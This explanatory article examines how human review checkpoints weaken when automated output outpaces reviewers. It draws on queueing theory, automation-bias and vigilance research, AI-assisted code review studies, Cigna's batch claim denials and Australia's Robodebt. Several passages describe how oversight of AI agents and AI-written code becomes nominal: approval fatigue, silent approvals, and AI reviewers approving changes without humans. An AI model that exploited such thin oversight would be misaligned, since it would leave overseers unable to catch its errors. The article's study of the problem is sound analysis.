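# Human checkpoints when automated analysis outpaces people

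## Why people fall behind automated analysis

A human checkpoint is a step at which a process waits for a person who can approve, change or stop it. Much of what now reaches these checkpoints is automated analysis, meaning work by software that ends in a finding, score, recommendation, draft or proposed action. There can be far more of it than people can read. In July 2026 a group of AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, had to rely on other AI agents for much of its analysis, and it describes them as often unreliable. Most checkpoints face a milder form of this problem, in which the flow of items grows faster than the number of people reviewing them. For example, a radiologist reads scans that software has already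 scored, or an engineer approves program changes that software has written.

How well a checkpoint works depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse. Review capacity is the number of items that the available people can examine properly in a given time. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous items that a reviewer, human or automated, stops. An office can clear its work every day and still have a catch rate near zero if its staff approve items without examining them. Such a checkpoint is a nominal review. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes nearly the same distinction. It calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the system's decisions and is not a formality or a symbolic gesture. If an operator accepts an output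 mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the decision as in effect automated, whoever signs it.

A person is in the loop when nothing happens until that person approves, and on the loop when the system acts while the person watches and can intervene. Usage varies widely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies "in the loop" to anyone who takes an active part in a system's operation, including people who label data or give feedback. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of speed because it makes clear whether the work waits when the person is late or goes ahead unchecked.

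### Why a fixed human step fails suddenly

A single reviewer who takes an average of six minutes per item can examine ten items an hour. If eight items arrive every hour, the reviewer keeps up with twelve minutes to spare, but an average item still spends half an hour at the checkpoint. If 9.5 arrive, the average rises to two hours. At ten or more, the backlog grows without limit, so there is no stable average. Increasing the flow of work by less than a fifth, from 8 items to 9.5, therefore quadruples the average time at the checkpoint, even though the reviewer can still examine items faster than they arrive.

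The standard formula for such a queue is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where W is the average time an item spends at the checkpoint, examination included, μ is the service rate (how many items the reviewer can examine in an hour) and λ is the arrival rate. The derivation is short. A general law of queues, Little's law, equates the average number of items at the checkpoint with λW. A new item finds that many ahead of it, each of which needs 1/μ hours on average, and then needs 1/μ hours itself. So W = (λW + 1)/μ, and solving for W gives the formula.

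| Items arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time at the checkpoint | Average number of items there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |
| 10 or more | 100% | no limit | no limit |

The formula rests on fairly strict assumptions. Items arrive one at a time and independently, at a steady average rate. Examination times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). One reviewer takes the items in order, none of them drops out, and the queue has had time to settle. Real checkpoints break most of these conditions, but the curve keeps its general shape. If every item took exactly six minutes, the average stay would fall to 18 minutes at eight arrivals an hour and 63 minutes at 9.5, so the curve would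 be gentler but still rise steeply near ten. The queue would disappear below ten arrivals an hour only if items also arrived at perfectly even intervals. Software that works in batches makes arrivals less even. If it delivers 80 items at nine in the morning, the last one waits until almost five in the afternoon, even if nothing else arrives all day.

When items arrive faster than a reviewer can check them, the backlog grows every hour. Suppose a reviewer can check ten items an hour, and a new tool doubles the flow from eight an hour to sixteen. Six items an hour then go unchecked. By the end of an eight-hour day, 48 are left, which is nearly five hours of work, and new items will keep arriving at sixteen an hour the next morning. The reviewer is working as fast as a week earlier, when the queue looked normal.

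The assumption that the reviewer keeps taking six minutes per item may also be wrong. A person with 48 items waiting can clear them by spending less time on each. At sixteen items an hour, that means three minutes and 45 seconds per item. The backlog disappears and delivery times look healthy again, but the queue doesn't show whether the catch rate has fallen. To detect rushed checking, managers need an independent measurement, such as seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real items to test whether reviewers catch them.

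### What happens to the reviewer

People also examine things differently once a machine has examined them. The best-known form is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on a series of experiments, distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence.

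In the experiment most relevant to checkpoints, 80 students used a simplified cockpit display. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never did. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on six others. On average, students without the aid missed 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. The aided students followed the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the instruments contradicted it, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. They guessed on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so naive trust does not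 explain their errors.

Aviation Today (2000), a trade magazine, described what appears to be the same experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But in Skitka's data, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. The aid improved performance overall but worsened it on the events where the aid was wrong, which are the only events where anyone would want a human check.

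A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did instructing students that they must verify every message or showing the word "Verify" beside each one on the screen. Training that described the bias itself reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary instructions, but did not change errors of omission. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which perhaps made this a hard test of working in pairs, and students in a laboratory have little at stake. But professionals also seem to be susceptible to the bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

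Research on vigilance is older and began with people who had no automated advice. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for the occasional double step of its pointer. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research since then, reports that detection had dropped clearly after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. The decline is real but limited. In three curves that the review reproduces from different laboratories, people detected between roughly 67% and 85% of signals at the start, and between just over 50% and 75% after 80 minutes or two hours.

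Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from its background, or they may demand more evidence before reporting one. Experiments by Broadbent and Gregory in the 1960s pointed to growing caution, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in 1963. Also in 1963, Jerison and Pickett raised a simpler possibility, that people stop looking. The difference could matter considerably in practice, since a reviewer who has grown reluctant to object might respond to a change in what the organisation rewards, while one who has stopped looking presumably needs an interruption or a rest.

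At a checkpoint, an item stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, whereas the signals Mackworth's subjects watched for came and went. Reviewers still miss rare errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this effect for self-paced searches in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when targets fell from half of the trials to 1%.

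The strongest evidence from actual work comes from a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of the cases read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The comparison is imperfect because the second reading was in a laboratory and the readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. False alarms were also more common in the laboratory, at 27% against 20%.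 That difference was not statistically significant, but it fits readers having become more willing to call something a cancer rather than better at seeing one.

If the low-prevalence effect extends to automated analysis, which is an extrapolation, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as the software improves. Suppose they miss 12% of errors when half of 1,000 items are wrong, and 30% when one item in a hundred is wrong. They then miss 60 errors with the poor software and three with the good software. The good software still gives a much better result, but the reviewers now examine 1,000 items to stop seven errors, and someone will eventually ask whether they are needed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

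People often fall behind AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, because the agents ask for permission so many times. After granting many similar requests, users no longer pay close attention to what the requests contain, which is called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as part of a larger overload, in which the user must also follow the agent's plan, its choice of tools and its exchanges with other programs, all of which appear faster than anyone can read them. Their position paper reports no experiment on this point, and the existing measurements come from coding agents.

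### The hardest interventions and the least practice

These weaknesses matter more when the work left to people is hard, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on the control of industrial plants, argues that it usually is. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with those they could not work out how to automate. Without the easier tasks, the operator also loses the daily practice that made the difficult ones manageable. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge of the process, which people retrieve well only if they retrieve it often. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may therefore be inexperienced when taking over, usually when something has gone wrong and the task calls for more skill than normal.

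People also fall behind because they lack context. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must intervene at once in a process that has been running itself has no such preparation and decides on minimal information. Bainbridge also noted that requiring operators to write down readings is a classic way to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can fill in many modern approval forms just as inattentively.

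Of Bainbridge's arguments, the one about speed applies most widely outside the control room. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more dimensions and more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear what standard the person should use, and Bainbridge considered the job impossible.

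The paper argues from other people's studies, and Bainbridge acknowledged some of its limits herself. She went further than the evidence when she inferred from Mackworth's work that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour where very little happens. The laboratory curves show that people still detect signals, but fewer of them. Her operator must also take over a running process and steady it, while many reviewers need only refuse an item. She recommended automatic shut-down for processes that can be stopped simply and at low cost, and she allowed that operators who face frequent alarms stay in practice. The loss of skill therefore matters most where interventions are rare and stopping is difficult or dangerous, as in an aircraft, though Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to people who oversee AI agents. The point about speed applies even without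 these conditions.

A checkpoint that no longer catches much can still last for years, because it also determines who is responsible. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times opinion column in The Straits Times, cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for the person in that position, the "moral crumple zone". That person absorbs the blame when the larger system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

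### The possible responses

An organisation whose reviewers have fallen behind can add more of them or make them faster, often with more software. It can also slow the machine. Bainbridge noted that a person who must follow a computer's decisions in detail needs the computer to work at a rate and by methods the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. The organisation can change the process, for example by moving the person to another step or by routing, which means using a rule to decide which items go to a person, to how many people, or to none. Or it can drop the check. In the queue, more or faster reviewers raise the service rate μ and a slower machine lowers the arrival rate λ, while routing lowers the λ that reaches the person and leaves the machine's pace unchanged. If the organisation does none of these things, either the backlog grows or reviewers check each item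 less thoroughly.

Automated work outpaced human review in all six cases compared here: code review at a company that doubled its output, insurance claims and welfare debts decided in bulk, military target selection, approval prompts for coding agents, breast cancer screening in which AI sorts the scans, and limits and halts in stock trading. In three cases the human check stayed where it was and became less thorough, while in the other three people rebuilt the process around the check.

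## Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers who work on a shared program rarely change it directly. They edit a copy and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. Colleagues can see which lines differ, comment on them, ask for changes, and approve or refuse. Many companies require at least one colleague's approval before a merge, so each change has to wait for a person.

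Code review is meant to find defects before users do. It also means that a second person knows how the code works and is partly responsible for the change. Reviews were often light even before software wrote much of the code, so any decline since then started from a modest level. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals.

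### A target of twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, revised November 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

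A plain before-and-after comparison would credit AI with everything else that changed in those months. He and colleagues therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on the fact that developers started using AI at different times. Suppose one developer starts in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while colleagues who don't use AI go from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose by 30%, but output rose by 10% without AI, so the design attributes only the remaining 18% to AI (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18). A regression makes such comparisons for all developers and months at once:

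log(y_it) = α_i + δ_t + β·Adopted_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of pull requests from developer i in month t, α_i is that developer's usual level, and δ_t is the effect of whatever affected everyone that month. Adopted_it is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, and ε_it is what remains unexplained. The estimate of β is 0.201, an average increase of about 22% in pull requests.

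The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the output of developers who adopted it would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Output was flat before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. Developers who already use AI can also end up in the comparison group for those who start later, which distorts the result if the effect grows with use. Two methods that avoid this problem give increases of about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that builds up over months. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, though they are more confident that output rose than they are about the size of the increase.

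How much of the increase AI caused hardly matters to the reviewers, who received the extra pull requests either way. But the causal design covers the developers' output, not the company-wide decline in review, which He and colleagues report as a single series over time without a comparison group.

### The capacity gap

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times over early 2025, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

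The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals, in which a person approves without writing anything, held at about 50%.

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests was growing. The table applies the percentages to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and to the corresponding 310 later on, and it counts every human review without a comment as a silent approval. The results are rough because the published figures are rounded and may not all refer to the same months.

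| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

With 1.5 times as many reviewers, commented reviews per person barely rose, while silent approvals per person nearly doubled. He et al. found the same pattern in individual records. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Three a month is so few that lack of time may not be the whole explanation, although reviewers also had their own code to write.

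A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. The study didn't record how long reviewers spent reading, so it can't separate careful approvals from careless ones. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests that received a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours of the first edit. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests together, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because a smaller share went through the slow review queue.

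Late in the period, the company deliberately removed the human checkpoint for some pull requests and began sending them through AI review and automatic approval. Most of the others still required human approval, but a typical approval came without a comment.

Reviewers did not review AI-written code less thoroughly than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the rest to get a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, but did not need more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code.

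### What flat merge and revert rates prove

If people were examining less, more defects might have reached the main version. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. But they did not measure the share of defects that reviewers caught, which would have required something like planting errors on purpose.

The merge rate, the share of pull requests that end up in the main version, is the weakest of the measures. It fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. But reviewers could reach 100% by approving everything unread, and stopping bad changes would lower the rate, so a steady rate is compatible with either better or worse checking. He and colleagues acknowledge this when they note that the gate had changed. Merging also depends on whether anyone takes an interest in the change. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of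 3,109 pull requests from coding agents, found that 45.2% were merged when only automated reviewers had looked at them and 68.4% when only people had. Authors or maintainers had abandoned about a third of the first group, some of which may have been good code.

Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because something broke. At the company, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start. If the thinner review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, this share would probably have risen. But a revert requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo it. Developers can write a fix instead, and AI makes that easier. At the usage level of April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.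 Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

They checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes unusually often. Within a week of merging one, an author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after merging other code. The author was also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra fixes seem to reflect a busier author. This is a sensible way to test whether AI-written code is worse than other code, but not whether thinner review did harm, because both groups had the same chance of a human review. If review had become less thorough for all code, defects would have risen in both groups and the comparison would show no difference.

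Longer-term evidence is less reassuring, though not alarming. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites work by Rahman and Shihab, who tracked how long code survives before someone changes it. Developers changed agent-written code less often than human-written code, but when they did, the change was more often a correction. A check over 7 or 14 days, like the company's, would miss most faults that are slow to appear.

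The company's results are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. The results don't show whether reviewers were still catching the problems they used to catch. The old reviews may also have caught little, since half of all pull requests already went through without a comment, or the AI reviewers may have found as much as people had. Reverts and bug fixes also don't measure the other purposes of review. If only the author has read a change, and software wrote most of it, perhaps nobody understands it well.

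He and colleagues studied one company that was keen on AI, with no cap on spending for tools and many new code repositories, so they regard the productivity gain as closer to an upper bound than an average. Their quality measures cover a short period and miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They advise other companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. This advice follows from the findings, but the study did not test it.

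### Agent-written code on GitHub

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular public projects on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and 23% had comments only from other agents. People visibly took part in 15.9%.

In repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents with human authors, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human authors' pull requests. Subtracting these repositories from the total leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, of which only about 10% had any visible human involvement. The low overall figure therefore comes mainly from projects outside the comparison, and reflects where agents work more than any neglect of machine-written code by reviewers.

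*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI research projects. Human review became rarer as signs of automation increased. However, the gap between AI-assisted and other pull requests disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts were responsible for most of the gap.

People did comment differently on the agents' pull requests. In the shared repositories, about 26% of those comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of comments on human-written pull requests. An instruction may follow from a careful reading, or the person may only be passing on an error message.

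These percentages aren't directly comparable to the company's 68%, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it silently. The closest company figure is the 21% of pull requests on which a person commented, which falls between the 15.9% for all the agents' pull requests and the 30.1% for those in the shared repositories.

Review has not declined in all public projects, either. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of repositories with agent-written pull requests that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Projects that merged only some of them without review appeared to choose which ones. They skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, and 25% of bug fixes. For human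 authors, the rates were only 8% to 14%. Maintainers seem to have informally started choosing what to review by risk, which He and colleagues want companies to do in advance. It is unknown whether the maintainers judged the risks correctly, and a faulty test can let later defects through.

Companies also differ in what they allow an automated reviewer to do. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any, whereas GitHub's agent can approve. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026), Boonstra describes a pull request at Google's Office of the CTO that was too large for any single reviewer to grasp. The team now attaches an AI-written summary of likely problems to each pull request, and reviewers in distant time zones may approve it on condition that the tests pass. The summary saves reading time,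 but a reviewer who relies on it may make the errors of omission that Skitka measured. Boonstra gives no figures on what reviewers catch.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, in an article reproduced by SoylentNews, that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers in its retail business to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. A faulty software deployment had taken down Amazon's website and shopping app for nearly six hours that month. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents," listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, and said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. Amazon already had ordinary code review, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* pointed out, so the new requirement was a separate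 approval for AI-assisted work.

Amazon said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's account is hard to reconcile with press reports. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document, and that the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

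Even as reported, the rule has weaknesses. It would require senior engineers to review changes because AI helped make them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests grew to about 90% of the total. If Amazon's share were anywhere near that, the rule would send almost everything that junior and mid-level engineers write to a smaller group of people, who would soon be overloaded too. If Amazon's version of the wiki incident is right, a senior engineer reviewing only AI-written code might never have seen the mistake.

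NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a later 90-day "code safety reset" that required engineers to document each change to 335 critical systems and get two reviews before deploying it. The requirement seems to apply regardless of how the code was written, so it could be consistent with Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI.

Amazon does not appear to have published how many changes its senior engineers reviewed under either measure, how long they had for each, which ones they blocked, or whether outages became less frequent. By November 2026, it had also revised its role guidelines to put results for customers ahead of how much AI an engineer uses, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026).

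## Insurance claims and welfare debts decided in bulk

Developers can revert a faulty change to a program, but when an organisation decides claims or debts thousands at a time, the person affected by each error has to notice and dispute it, and may have to pay in the meantime. The American health insurer Cigna and the Australian government both made such decisions with simple software rules, years before today's AI tools. Cigna still had a doctor sign every refusal, whereas Australia, in the main phase of the scheme known as Robodebt, stopped having officials find out what each person had actually earned.

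### A doctor's signature on every batch

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. Usually, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides. In a March 2023 investigation of Cigna with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that, according to former executives, a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Reviewing a claim for a cheap test cost more than the bill, so Cigna paid those claims without review.

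For a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each one. Software compared the codes on each claim with the list. It approved claims that matched and sent the others to a medical director, who signed the denials in batches. Former employees said that the directors did not open patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

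Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At one minute per claim, they would have taken 5,000 hours, enough to occupy about 16 doctors full time for two months. ProPublica did not explain how Cigna calculated the average, and the former doctor's estimate works out to only 0.2 seconds per claim. Neither figure is precise, but at either speed a doctor could not have read the claims one by one. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, about 40 hours' work at the average speed. Two others denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. If the total of 300,000 covers the same two months, these three doctors signed most of the denials.

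In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying every claim for the test without review. Its staff estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review could have cost more than that, so the expense of human review had protected patients from small denials. The much cheaper check made it worthwhile for Cigna to create extra work for its reviewers, whereas the reviewers at the software company that doubled its output were overwhelmed by extra work.

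No published figure shows how many proposed denials the directors rejected, so it is unknown how often they caught wrong ones. Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. If wrongly refused patients appealed no more often than others, about 95% of the wrong refusals would stand. They probably do appeal more often, but appealing takes persistence. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

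Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the review happens after treatment, nobody is denied care. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, but it did not list the patient's medical records.

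### Where the Cigna litigation stands

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, on behalf of a proposed class of people with similar denials. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

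The plaintiffs' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because doctors used PxDx. The judge disagreed, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plans, even if Cigna had broad discretion to interpret them. The claim that Cigna had breached its duties as plan administrator therefore survived, as did a claim under California's unfair competition law.

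Other parts of the case failed. The judge dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six named plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, had not gone through PxDx. Cigna had given evidence that each PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had no such letters, and the three plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this.

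A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The filing proposed that the plaintiffs have until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and that written arguments continue until March 2027. A similar class action, Snyder v. The Cigna Group, is under way in Connecticut. As of late August 2026, neither side had reported a ruling on how long the doctors spent on claims or whether PxDx was unlawful.

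### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australian welfare payments for people of working age depend on what they earn each fortnight. The tax office, however, held their income as totals for a year or for a period of employment. Robodebt compared these totals with the fortnightly earnings that people had reported to the welfare agency. Where the two did not match and the person did not supply an explanation, the software could spread the tax figure evenly. For a full year's income the calculation was simply:

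assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Averaging gives the correct result for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified rule that reduces benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 a fortnight. She receives a demand for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

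Before the online system began in 2016, a departmental officer examined a mismatch and could obtain payslips or ask the employer what the person had earned and when. The online system passed that work to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from years earlier. If they did not respond or could not provide the details, the system could calculate a debt from the average without an officer examining the case.

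Officers had handled about 20,000 of these cases a year, but by late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 a week. To keep the old check at that volume, it would have needed roughly 52 times as many officers working at the same pace. The government could have kept investigating fewer mismatches, but the scheme's expected savings depended on pursuing far more.

The EDPS describes Robodebt differently. In its account, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal policies and targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. The two accounts may concern different phases, since officials handled more of the work in some versions of the scheme than in others. In both accounts, the department raised debts without establishing what people had earned in each fortnight, which even a conscientious officer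 could not have worked out from the averaged figure alone.

Appeals were again the remaining check. From 2017, tribunal members set aside some debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal those decisions, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. It stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law.

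When the Federal Court approved the first class-action settlement in June 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government agreed to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected and cancel the rest. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

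### What the law requires of the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

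An organisation can get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign each result and saying that a person decided. The EU Court of Justice limited this workaround in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank might be unable to explain the score and the agency would not have to, since it had made no decision.

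The court set no numerical threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Separate EU rules govern police data, but the example shows why it is hard to tell from an agreement rate how heavily people rely on a score. Officers who never think about the score would nearly always agree with it, but so might careful officers using a very good system.

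Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

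The duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an EU law simplifying the rules, postponed them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and decisions to grant or reclaim welfare benefits, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

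Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover systems like these two. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Cigna's software looked up codes on a list, and Robodebt calculated averages by division. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it could apply to both kinds of system in the EU.

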